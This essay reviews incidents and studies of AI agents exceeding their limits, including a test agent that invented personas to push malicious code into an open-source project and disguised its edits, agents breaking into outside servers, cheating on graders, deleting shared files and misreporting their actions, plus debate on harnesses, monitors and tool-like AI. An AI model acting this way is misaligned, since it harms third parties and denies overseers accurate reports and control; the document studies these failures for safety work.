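In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. To measure everything the models could do, it deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It did not tell the agents to leave outside systems alone or to avoid deceiving people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says it had previously been unclear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

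Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer for approval, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files directly to real people. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm, though it says that in several cases the agent failed only because people were vigilant.

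Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considers this the clearest example it has seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

AISI believes the agent acted this way to complete its task, and lists persistence, a difficult task, open internet access and the lack of any prohibition among the causes. In several runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. That fits the evidence from the office tasks and ExploitGym, where agents mostly overstepped when they had no permitted way to finish. Having no permitted way to finish therefore makes overstepping more likely, but in some of AISI's runs the agent overstepped even though it had all the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

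AISI calls the evidence mixed and can't yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test.

The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, when an alert about unusual data transfers led staff to check what the agents were doing. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system that tracked the agents' actions as they worked. Closer supervision would probably have made the episode much shorter, but the dates don't show whether the agents became more likely to overstep over those days.

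### Misbehaviour in everyday use

All these agents were taking part in tests of hacking ability, with safeguards off. The Australian man's assistant was doing an ordinary errand when it exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system and cancelled a stranger's reservation. As in the tests, each unauthorised action brought the agent closer to something a person had asked for.

Other unwanted actions in everyday use have little to do with pursuing a goal. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts by Meta employees reporting that the company's Muse agent did things nobody requested. They worried that it was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. Constantin's *An extreme privacy violation* (2026) adds that the agent read messages in the private messaging app Signal, posted bank balances and invented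 purchases. If Muse was confusing accounts, the fault may lie in how the system stores conversations, in which case a less persistent model would have done the same. Meta calls these isolated incidents.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers a larger set of 3,607 reports from users' public complaints, mostly by people who use agents for programming. The project describes its entries as "Reports, not verified events." An AI model sorted them into categories that can overlap. About 43% involve "overeagerness", which includes agents overriding permissions to get a job done, 17% involve destructive actions, and just under 7% involve unauthorised access. The model rated nearly four-fifths of the incidents as negligible or minor and 121 as severe.

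Complaints like these are a poor guide to how often agents do too little, because users are less likely to notice skipped work. Suppose the owner of the booking website asks an agent to check ten years of reservations for impossible dates. The agent checks the first 500, finds nothing wrong and reports that all of them are fine. The owner learns of the problem only if a guest arrives on a day when the hotel has no record of their booking. The project has no main category just for skipped work, so such reports probably fall under reward hacking or "other misalignment", a category almost as large as overeagerness.

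Researchers can find skipped work by setting tasks where they already know what a complete job involves. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models this way, on multi-step tasks where they could skip a verification step, infer the answer from information near the task or tamper with the functions that evaluate their work. The lowest exploit rate was 0%, for one of the Claude models. In 72% of the cases where a model cheated, its written reasoning included an explicit justification, so someone reading it would have had a good chance of noticing.

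Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is less reliable. In a separate AISI test, five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

The same reward can encourage an agent to skip work or to break into a server. In the weekend database move, an agent could pass Monday's count by inventing the missing 4,000 reservations or by breaking into the hotel's server. Skipping work, unlike breaking in, ends a run early, so if an agent often skips work, its shortest runs may be among its worst. Training models to be less willing to leave a job unfinished should reduce skipped work, but it could make intrusions more common if nothing in the reward discourages them.

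### How much models differ

MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) says that modern agents "often cheat". How often depends heavily on the model. The security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison in December 2026, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the results, including several that Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

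| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly to include crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

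The uncertainty is large because each version of a scenario ran only five times. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the tracker can't reliably rank models whose rates are a few points apart. But chance can't explain the difference between 4.1% and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Agents evidently don't have to cheat more as they become more capable. Two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, made all seven of the models with the lowest cheating rates, and newer models cheated less than older ones from the same developer. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 models had rates between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below that of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

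This doesn't show that capability makes agents honest. Developers have also been training newer models not to cheat, and a stronger agent has less reason to look for a shortcut because it can finish more ordinary tasks honestly. It would lose that advantage on an impossible task. A fairer comparison would give each model tasks at its own 50% time horizon, so that all of them got stuck about equally often. If GPT-6.2 Astra still cheated least, its low rate would be due more to restraint than to skill. Stronger models may also be better at recognising tests or at cheating in ways graders miss.

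An agent that rarely misbehaves can still do a lot of harm, because a more capable agent can do more damage each time. Mythos 5 kept up several false identities in AISI's test, which a much weaker model could hardly have done. Suppose one agent cheats in 60% of its runs and each case costs its user $1, while another cheats in 1% and each case costs $100. The first agent's cheating costs an average of 60 cents per run, and the second's costs $1. People also tend to give the best agents the most work and the widest access. Even at Gray Swan's lowest rate, a million runs would include about 8,000 with cheating.

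### One model can have many rates

How often a model misbehaves can vary widely with its situation. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised target in 48% of OpenAI's tests on difficult or impossible tasks, but AISI found unsanctioned actions in only one of its 35 runs, or about 3%. Both organisations tested the model without safeguards, so the difference probably comes from the tasks and from what each organisation counted.

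Agents are also more likely to cheat after seeing other agents do so. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

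Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when given a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

Because Vaid controlled what the agents saw, these experiments are stronger evidence that one agent's behaviour can spread to others than the Hugging Face records are. They also suggest that risk could rise as a group works for longer, because the longer agents share a record, the more likely it is that one has cheated and the others have seen it. Most benchmarks test agents working alone, so the misbehaviour rates they measure could be far too low for the same agents in a team.

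### Why incident counts are not rates

Sources count incidents differently. In September, *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) listed three major incidents in which agents had escaped their sandboxes. One was AISI's, but AISI says its agents never escaped, because it had given them internet access. Anthropic counts six runs as three incidents. AISI lists 19 actions, but most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

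The rate of incidents depends heavily on which runs are included in the total. Anthropic found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found them in ten of 122, or about 1 in 12, which is roughly 1,900 times as high. Although Mythos 5 appears in both sets, the two rates measure different things. AISI opened the internet in every run and counted any action outside the scope of the test. Anthropic counted only break-ins and divided by all the runs in which Claude could have got online. It doesn't say how many of those runs actually had internet access. If 1,000 did, the rate among them would be 0.6%.

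AISI reports how many runs the two main models had. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models had no cases in 44 runs, but that is an average of only about nine runs each, too few to rule out overstepping. A model that oversteps in 5% of its runs would still have a 63% chance of completing nine runs without incident. The nine Mythos 5 cases were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

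The most important figure missing for the claims about longer runs is the number of steps. Suppose two companies each report ten incidents. One ran 1,000 agents for 100 steps each, and the other ran 100 agents for 1,000 steps each. Agents misbehaved in 1% of the first company's runs and 10% of the second's, but both companies had one incident per 10,000 steps.

The number of incidents also depends on how often agents get stuck. In the office tasks, forbidden shortcuts were about nine times as common when the permitted route was blocked. A company whose agents often run into broken tools could therefore report many more incidents than a rival using the same model. Public reports rarely include the number of runs in which an agent got stuck.

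The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic found the break-ins, the earliest of which dated from April, only when it reviewed old records in July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed them. Moody writes that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki as a message board, and that OpenAI apparently knew for months before it told the public. A developer that never searches its records, or doesn't publish what it finds, will look safer than one that searches carefully and publishes the results.

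Searches for misbehaviour can miss real cases or flag innocent runs. When the US standards agency NIST looked for cheating in old test records, people confirmed every case of successful cheating that it reported, so there should be few false alarms. But NIST warned that its tool could have missed other cases, and that the figures were not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". False alarms are a serious problem when misbehaviour is rare. A reviewer that wrongly flagged one innocent run in a thousand would have produced about 141 false alarms in Anthropic's records, compared with six real cases.

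Users' complaints don't show how often agents misbehave, because the total number of runs is unknown. The 3,607 reports could come from a hundred thousand runs or a hundred million, and people are more likely to write about a deleted database than about a job that went well. The number of complaints can also rise while the rate falls. If complaints doubled in a year when the number of runs tripled, complaints per run would fall by a third.

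Companies hold most of the missing figures. They could publish how many runs and steps their agents completed, how many runs reached an obstacle with no permitted way round it, and what share of the run records their reviewers checked. They could also estimate how much the reviewers miss by planting known cases of misbehaviour among the records and counting how many they find.

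## Does the behaviour come from the model or from the system around it?

OpenAI first saw the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", as it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Outside critics are divided between similar explanations. If the fault lay in the system around the model, the same model could do the same work safely in a better system, but if the model has learned to behave this way, the problem will probably return in the next one.

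### The case against the system

In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames the loop in which a harness keeps acting on a language model's output. He says the model contributes only plausible text, meaning text that could have appeared in the documents it learned from. Such text doesn't have to respect any norm, which is why chatbots invent quotations. Text that ignores norms is annoying in a chatbot, but in a loop with hacking tools, the harness turns it into actions.

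Newport imagines asking a junior engineer to break into a test server. The engineer would understand that the point is to test that server, and would never steal the answers from somewhere else. A model might propose stealing them, perhaps because it has read many riddles whose right answer is to do something unexpected. Developers try to correct this with post-training, the further training that shapes a model's responses. Newport thinks this works reasonably well for a chatbot's tone but is "much too crude" to teach human norms. He compares running such an agent unwatched for days to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. If the dog jumps the fence and damages some cars, the mistake was attaching the tool, and nobody should say that the dog has "gone rogue".

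The incidents support much of this criticism. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it didn't run them on the evaluations that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents got into Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) points out that every agent could reach a shared component with network access, which he considers a classic isolation failure. Browser makers put more barriers behind a sandbox because they assume attackers will eventually get through it, an assumption Horatau says OpenAI did not work on.

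Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist writing in GeekWire, also wants better barriers. But while Newport thinks agents go wrong because a model's output is unpredictable, Etzioni thinks they go wrong because an AI will pursue its goal whether or not people like the implications. In each incident, the agent had to win a game, and breaking in was the shortest path to a high score.

Etzioni would therefore limit "what an agent can touch rather than what it wants", using software that the model doesn't control, much as a circuit breaker protects a house whatever caused the surge. He argues that better training can't replace such limits, because an agent that behaves well 99.9% of the time would still commit a thousand violations in every million tasks. Limits also work whatever the agent believes, even if it wrongly thinks it is offline, as Claude did in Anthropic's tests.

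The evidence fits Etzioni's view of the model better than Newport's. In the office tasks, agents took permitted shortcuts almost only when these helped to finish the task. Merely erratic output should not depend so heavily on whether an action helps. Newport could reply that people in stories also cut corners when they are stuck, so a model that imitates them will do the same. But the model would then be producing plausible text that reliably leads towards finishing the task, which is the kind of behaviour that worries Newport's critics.

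Etzioni's account has a gap too. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) make a similar argument in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, comparing agents to genies that grant the words of a wish and ignore what the wisher meant. But the agents at Hugging Face also went against the words of their instructions, and often recognised this. That also weakens Newport's contrast with the junior engineer, because these agents could state the limit correctly but lacked a strong enough tendency to act on it.

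### The case that the model has learned it

The journalist Garrison Lovely, writing in Obsolete, thinks the best explanation is that training makes models more capable and also teaches them to cheat. Models have recently become capable enough that their cheating sometimes involves escaping human control and hacking real organisations. The podcaster Robert Wiblin similarly says that developers train models to be "very aggressive about convincing us that they've solved the problem".

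If Lovely is right, the disabled safeguards explain less of the behaviour than they seem to. AISI had switched off the filters against misuse, but Mythos 5 tried to deceive people even though it had been trained to be helpful, honest and harmless.

The behaviour has also appeared in systems from different organisations, including OpenAI, Alibaba and AISI, and in tasks quite unlike hacking, such as a contest to train a small language model. Nobody in these cases asked the agent to leave its sandbox or deceive anyone. But all these systems used the loop that Newport describes, so we can't tell from the incidents alone whether the loop or the training was responsible.

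An experiment that changes only the model is more useful. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes four models trained on coding tasks with reinforcement learning. The models had already learned about the test environment from synthetic documents, but their instructions during reinforcement learning did not mention cheating. All four learned to cheat. In another version, the instructions described three ways to cheat, and forbidding them delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. Because the models' surroundings stayed the same, the rise in cheating during training must come from what they learned. The experiment doesn't show that they would have found the same cheats without the documents.

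Lovely argues that OpenAI's agents could have both followed a faulty reward function and escaped control, just as a bus can have faulty brakes and also run a red light. Some sceptics had said that the agents only followed a faulty function, so they had not really gone rogue or escaped control. But a faulty reward would explain how the agents came to behave as they did, and "escaped control" describes what they did. Lovely also notes that an AI escaping while pursuing a faulty reward is a classic scenario in warnings about AI.

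Lovely's reply removes an objection but doesn't show what caused the behaviour, because OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without the faulty rewards. It is also unclear how far the learned behaviour extends. It would be easier to fix if it appeared only in hacking tests than if it affected every difficult task.

### What "intrinsic" could mean

People who ask whether this behaviour is intrinsic to AI may have any of three claims in mind:

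- Any sufficiently intelligent system would behave this way, however its developers trained it.
- A particular model has learned to behave this way and will do so in many different harnesses.
- The behaviour appears only when a certain model works in a certain harness, and changing either one would remove it.

The claim about all intelligent systems is the weakest. Chess programs plan very well and never break the rules to win, and Newport makes the same point about an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. Language models that work as agents also vary greatly in how often they cheat, and some of the most capable rarely do. These examples don't refute Soares's argument, because it concerns only systems that can reliably finish long tasks full of surprises, and it allows their goals to include limits.

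If a model has learned to misbehave, its rate of misbehaviour should stay fairly similar when it moves to another harness, and should change when developers retrain it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the rate stays similar across harnesses. Agents had to build programs that make predictions from data, and each task contained a shortcut that raised the public score but failed on hidden data. In one task, the same sources appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it.

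Prasad and colleagues found cheating in 57% of runs across seven models. When they moved two of the models from their makers' own harnesses to a shared one, GPT-5.4's rate went from 51% to 58% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 71% to 67%. Neither change was statistically significant. This suggests that the cheating came from the models rather than the harnesses, although the makers' harnesses may have resembled the shared one in whatever ways affect cheating.

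Some behaviour depends on both the model and the system around it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of text games that they could win by cheating. When they kept a memory from one game to the next, a model that had started cheating tended to cheat again. The surrounding program provided the memory, while the first cheat and the tendency to repeat it came from the model.

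### Whether talk of goals adds predictions

Newport and Lovely also disagree about whether to describe agents as having goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to decide such questions without looking for a goal inside the machine. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. The first, the physical stance, is to apply the laws of physics. The second, the design stance, is to rely on knowledge of how the thing is supposed to work. The third, the intentional stance, is to treat it as having beliefs and desires, and to predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true.

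Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. Hardly anyone could predict its next move from its circuits or code, but a good player can often predict it by assuming that the computer knows the rules and wants to win. The intentional stance is justified when it helps us predict things that a simpler description would miss. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is adds nothing to what physics already predicts.

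Many of the Hugging Face agents kept working for days after they could produce the correct flags, which gives us a way to test these explanations. We could predict this by assuming that the agents wanted to pass and believed the scorer would also read their records, but not by assuming only that they wanted the flag. Newport's account, which takes the design stance, predicts much less here because stopping and continuing would both be plausible text.

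OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning about the grader "metagaming". Attributing beliefs to the agents is more useful because they were wrong about the grader. Their false belief gave them a reason to continue that the real scoring rule did not.

However, the investigators identified that belief after the event, by reading the agents' written reasoning. An observer who can choose any beliefs and desires afterwards can make the intentional stance fit almost any behaviour. A fairer test would be to tell a random half of the agents at the start, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. If those agents are driven by passing the test, they should submit the flag and stop. If they continue anyway, something else is driving them, such as requests from other agents.

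Sometimes a simpler description predicts an agent's behaviour better than a goal does. For the SWE-Marathon agent that kept repeating one tool request, that description is "it is stuck in a loop".

Dennett's test applies to the whole agent, just as "it wants to win" describes a chess program and the computer running it together. So even where goals predict the agent's behaviour, the test can't show whether they belong to the model or to the system around it. To find out how much each contributes, researchers have to change one and keep the other the same.

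### Changing the harness around one model

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products than with the lighter, generic prompts it uses to evaluate research models.

The result is preliminary and hard to interpret, because OpenAI doesn't give the two rates, the number of runs or the name of the model. Its technical report attributes the drop to the Codex harness in one place and the ChatGPT harness in another. "Could fall" may also describe the best case. If the original rate was 50%, a 100-fold drop would still leave a compromise in one run in 200.

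More importantly, OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together. Its product prompts encourage the model to stay within bounds, so the new wording may account for most of the drop. OpenAI separately tested a Codex feature in which a second model reviews any action that needs special permission. This reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each incident record that OpenAI tested.

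Independent researchers have also found that the harness strongly affects how agents behave during ordinary work. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests and counted the actions that the user hadn't authorised. In one task, an agent had to tidy a folder that contained the only copy of some important passwords, and three of the four agents shown deleted the passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one harness and 27.7% in another. OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing, had the lowest rates.

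*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second study with the same lead author, seems to agree at first. It tested each of the 20 combinations of four harnesses and five models 500 times. The harness accounted for 56% of the variation in how often agents overstepped, the model for 21%, and the pairing of the two for the remaining 23%.

But the worst pair, at 57%, was the model GLM-5 in OpenHands, the harness that had looked safest before. The method may explain part of the reversal. *SNARE* also counted files that an agent added or deleted without being asked, and it steered each pair towards the situations that most often made that pair overstep, so different pairs faced different mixtures of tasks. In any case, a harness isn't equally safe with every model and task.

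*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found smaller effects when it tested six models on safety questions. The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, about 75% of the time in two kinds of harness, and 68.6% of the time in a third. A harness has few actions to block when a model is only answering questions, so these tests could easily miss effects that matter for agents.

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four models in five harnesses on following the rules of a simulated bank. The share of cases handled correctly varied by 11.5 percentage points across harnesses for one model, but by only 1.9 for another. When a second copy of the same model reviewed each action, violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4%. Many of the failures were mistakes in counting days, such as processing a cancellation after the deadline. These mistakes break the bank's rules, but they are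 little evidence of whether a model would knowingly ignore one.

### Changing the model inside one harness

Different models can also behave differently in the same harness. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) tested two models in the Codex harness on tasks where a coding agent could cause harm. Both completed 97.2% of the matching harmless tasks, so they were about equally capable, but their rates of harm differed by 39.3 percentage points. Across several harnesses, the choice of harness affected the stronger models more than the weaker ones.

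*ActBench* (2026) tested office agents that encountered malicious material. The gap between models reached 69.4 points, compared with 20.7 points between harnesses running the same model. Run length didn't explain the gap between models, because every model's median run took between 15 and 19.5 cycles.

These are the largest differences in the studies that allow both comparisons:

| Study | What it counts | Same model, different harness | Same harness, different model |
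|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Unauthorised actions on harmless requests | 26.6 points | 15.9 points |
| Prasad and colleagues | Cheating on prediction tasks | No significant difference | 22.8 points |
| Huyut | Errors under a bank's rules | 11.5 points | 7.7 points |
| *ActBench* | Harm after malicious input | 20.7 points | 69.4 points |

The 22.8-point figure covers the four models that Prasad and colleagues ran in the shared harness from the start, and excludes runs in which the agent logged no experiments. *ActBench* measures how well agents resist people who want to misuse them, not whether agents overstep on their own. *HarnessRisk* (2026) also studied attacks, and found that changing the harness could make them more than four times as successful against the same model.

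The results don't show whether the model or the harness matters more in general. A study will find that the harness matters more if it compares very different harnesses and rather similar models, and that the model matters more if it does the reverse.

### Why a large harness effect doesn't clear the model

Suppose the owner of the booking website is choosing between two models for the weekend database move. When the hotel's server rejects its login, model A tries to break in during 10% of runs and model B during 0.1%. An open harness lets every attempt succeed, while a restricted one stops 99 in every 100. The share of runs with a successful break-in would then be:

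| | Open harness | Restricted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 0.1% |
| Model B | 0.1% | 0.001% |

Each successful break-in needs both a model that tries and a harness that lets it succeed, so removing either one greatly reduces break-ins. Moving model A from the open harness to the restricted one cuts them 100-fold, and so does replacing model A with model B in the open harness. If the owner tested only model A, they would see only the effect of changing the harness and might conclude that the open harness was the whole problem.

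The example also shows why percentages like those in *SNARE* are easy to misread. A standard calculation on these four numbers assigns about a third of the variation to the model, a third to the harness and a third to the pairing. Replacing model B with a model that tries in 8% of runs raises the harness's share to about 98%, even though model A and both harnesses are unchanged. The model's share shrinks only because the two models are now nearly alike.

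Some harness controls, such as a network block, can work whatever the model has learned, but an instruction works only if the model follows it. When Prasad and colleagues added the same rule against invalid shortcuts to every model's prompt, GPT-5.4's cheating fell by 24 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8. If a prompt caused most of OpenAI's 100-fold drop, the model must already have been able to respect the limit once told about it. That would count against Newport's view that post-training is too crude to teach this.

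A better harness can also help by making the agent more competent. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, notes that Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on one set of tasks differs by 20 points or more between harnesses. An agent in a poor harness gets stuck more often, and stuck agents are more likely to look for a forbidden workaround. A better harness could therefore reduce cheating even if the model were just as willing to cheat.

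How well physical limits work depends more on the model than Etzioni's circuit breaker analogy suggests. Unlike an electric current stopped by a breaker, OpenAI's long-running model looked for a way around its sandbox. A restriction that stops 99 in 100 attempts by one model may stop far fewer by a model that is more skilled or more persistent. Long runs make this worse because they give the agent more time to search.

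OpenAI could learn much more by separating the effects of its new harness and its new prompt. It would test all four combinations of old and new harness and prompt on several models. It would also need to count attempts as well as successes, using the record of actions instead of the agent's own account, which can be false. In 26% of violations in Huyut's bank, the agent told the customer it hadn't done what it had just done.

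If the new prompt alone made attempts rare, the model mostly needed clearer instructions. If attempts stayed common and the new harness only blocked them, the model would still tend to break in, and would probably do so again where barriers were weaker.

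## Can useful AI be built with less agency?

Developers who add stronger barriers and clearer prompts are still building agents. They could instead build systems that only give advice, or that act only within narrow limits. People have debated whether such systems would be useful enough since before today's agents existed.

### Karnofsky's tools

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) while deciding whether to recommend donations to the institute, later renamed MIRI. He criticized the institute for assuming that any advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. It plans routes far better than he does, but a driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

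He described the difference as two short programs. Both calculate which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. An agent then carries out *A*, while a tool explains the result, including the likely side effects of *A* and other actions that would give a high *P*.

Karnofsky's proposal rests on three premises:

- Planning and acting are separate steps, so a programmer can leave out the acting. He thought this was true of nearly all software and suspected, without much confidence, that it was true of intelligence in general.
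- A tool has no reason to mislead its user, because nothing in its instructions tells it to maximise *P* in the world.
- Advice alone would be extremely useful.

Developers can still separate planning from acting in today's agents, for example by having the harness display each of the model's requests instead of carrying it out. But Karnofsky imagined a planning step that would give a person a list of scored actions to inspect, and a language model produces only a proposal and some written reasoning. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he later wrote that reinforcement learning might make agents easier to build than tools, and that modern methods made the transparency he had counted on very hard to achieve. He still saw some potential in tools but thought they would more likely prove infeasible. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky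 (2016) adds that he had once guessed the distinction between tools and agents explained why so few experts worried about AI, but no longer believed it.

Whether the premise about honesty holds depends on training. A model that has learned to make tests pass by any means may also recommend code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Displaying the model's requests instead of executing them prevents it from acting but doesn't change that habit.

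Another difficulty, raised in the short post *Tools want to become agents*, is that a tool asked for the best plan might propose carrying it out itself. The person asking presumably wants a plan that uses all the available resources, including the tool, so the best plan for repairing a program might be to let the AI repair it. A person would still have to agree, but many people would.

### Branwen's reply

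In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen thinks competition would lead agents to replace tool AIs. The first reason is that tool AIs have to wait for people. By Amdahl's law, if people account for a share *h* of the time a job takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole job at most 1/*h* times as fast. If people take up half the time, the job can go at most twice as fast, however good the AI becomes.

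People may also stop adding anything useful to the AI's work. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which examples to study learns more from each one than a system that studies whatever it is given. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen gives a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always act as a tool by only communicating, so it should do at least as well as one.

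The proof assumes that the agent has learned to recognize when acting doesn't help, as Branwen partly acknowledges. It also compares agents and tools only by their performance on the task, so an agent that breaks into a server to finish its work counts as outperforming a tool.

Many of the "actions" that Branwen credits with improving intelligence also happen inside the computation, such as deciding which part of an image to examine or how long to think. AlphaGo, for example, played itself on a simulated board. A trained model can keep these benefits without permission to run commands on anyone's computer. So this argument gives developers a reason to use actions in training, but little reason to leave the trained system unsupervised. The economic argument is a stronger objection to Karnofsky's proposal.

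### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected advanced AI to be a large collection of services. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives translation as an example. A superb AI translator might need to know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology, but its job ends when it has translated the text.

Drexler argues that people value AI for the services it provides, and that no single service needs every ability. Developers can build and improve a service separately from running it, so the finished service doesn't have to change itself. Training hard for a bounded task should also discourage unrelated activity, which wastes time and computing power.

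The last premise is the weakest. Training against waste doesn't discourage a forbidden shortcut, which may be the way to finish that uses the fewest resources. The agents working on ExploitGym had a bounded task, retrieving a flag, and still attacked Hugging Face. Drexler's later review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, adds the condition that the objective must also penalize effects outside the task. That helps, but graders often miss those effects.

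Drexler has a better answer to the worry about dishonest advice. Developers could train an AI adviser on how well its plans would work if the client followed them, and give it no credit for persuading the client to accept them. It would then earn no credit for hiding a plan's drawbacks. He concedes that competition may still favour advisers that tell people what they want to hear.

He mainly argues against general agents that modify themselves, and his proposed services include stable agents with limited tasks. An agent that spends a weekend moving a database could be one of them. He also admits there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that a group of services might start to behave like an agent.

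Four years later, Drexler thought the services model still fitted reality quite well. But he had expected specialised systems, and language models had instead combined many abilities in one system. This made general agents easier to build than he had thought, and he now considered their development likely. In *The Resource Frame* he still maintains that acting in the world is necessary for organisms but optional for AI. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, disagrees, arguing that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. GPT-6 Astra is still an agent, but its low rate of overstepping suggests that more effective models can at least learn to respect limits.

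### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build intelligent AI without goals. He and his colleagues described such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It combines a world model, which produces theories about what causes what, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions.

A language model can imitate authors who have goals. Scientist AI would instead be built to explain what people write and do, and to estimate how likely claims are to be true. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, who work with Bengio at the nonprofit LawZero, say that agency depends on three things: the actions available to a system, how far it pursues goals, and its intelligence. They want to limit the first two while increasing intelligence, whereas Karnofsky's tool limits only the available actions.

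Scientist AI could work alongside an agent as a guardrail. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes how it would estimate whether an action the agent proposes is likely to cause harm, and reject the action if so.

The cutoff is hard to choose for long runs because small risks add up. To keep the total risk of a 1,000-action run to 1%, the guardrail could allow an average risk of only about 1 in 100,000 per action. Estimates that small are hard to check, so the guardrail would also need to judge the run as a whole. OpenAI reached the same conclusion about its own monitor.

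A persistent agent may also try again after a rejection. If the guardrail misses 2% of harmful proposals, each independently, an agent that submits 100 different ones has an 87% chance of getting at least one through. Real misses would probably be less independent, because similar proposals would tend to either all get through or all be caught. Still, a harness should treat repeated rejections as a reason to stop the run.

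The guardrail must also check whether an action is authorized, as well as whether it is harmful. Suppose an agent moving the booking website's database wants to enter the partner hotel's server and copy reservations that the hotel would gladly have shared. This might do little damage, so a guardrail that checks only for harm could allow it. Checking whether the hotel has given permission would catch the intrusion.

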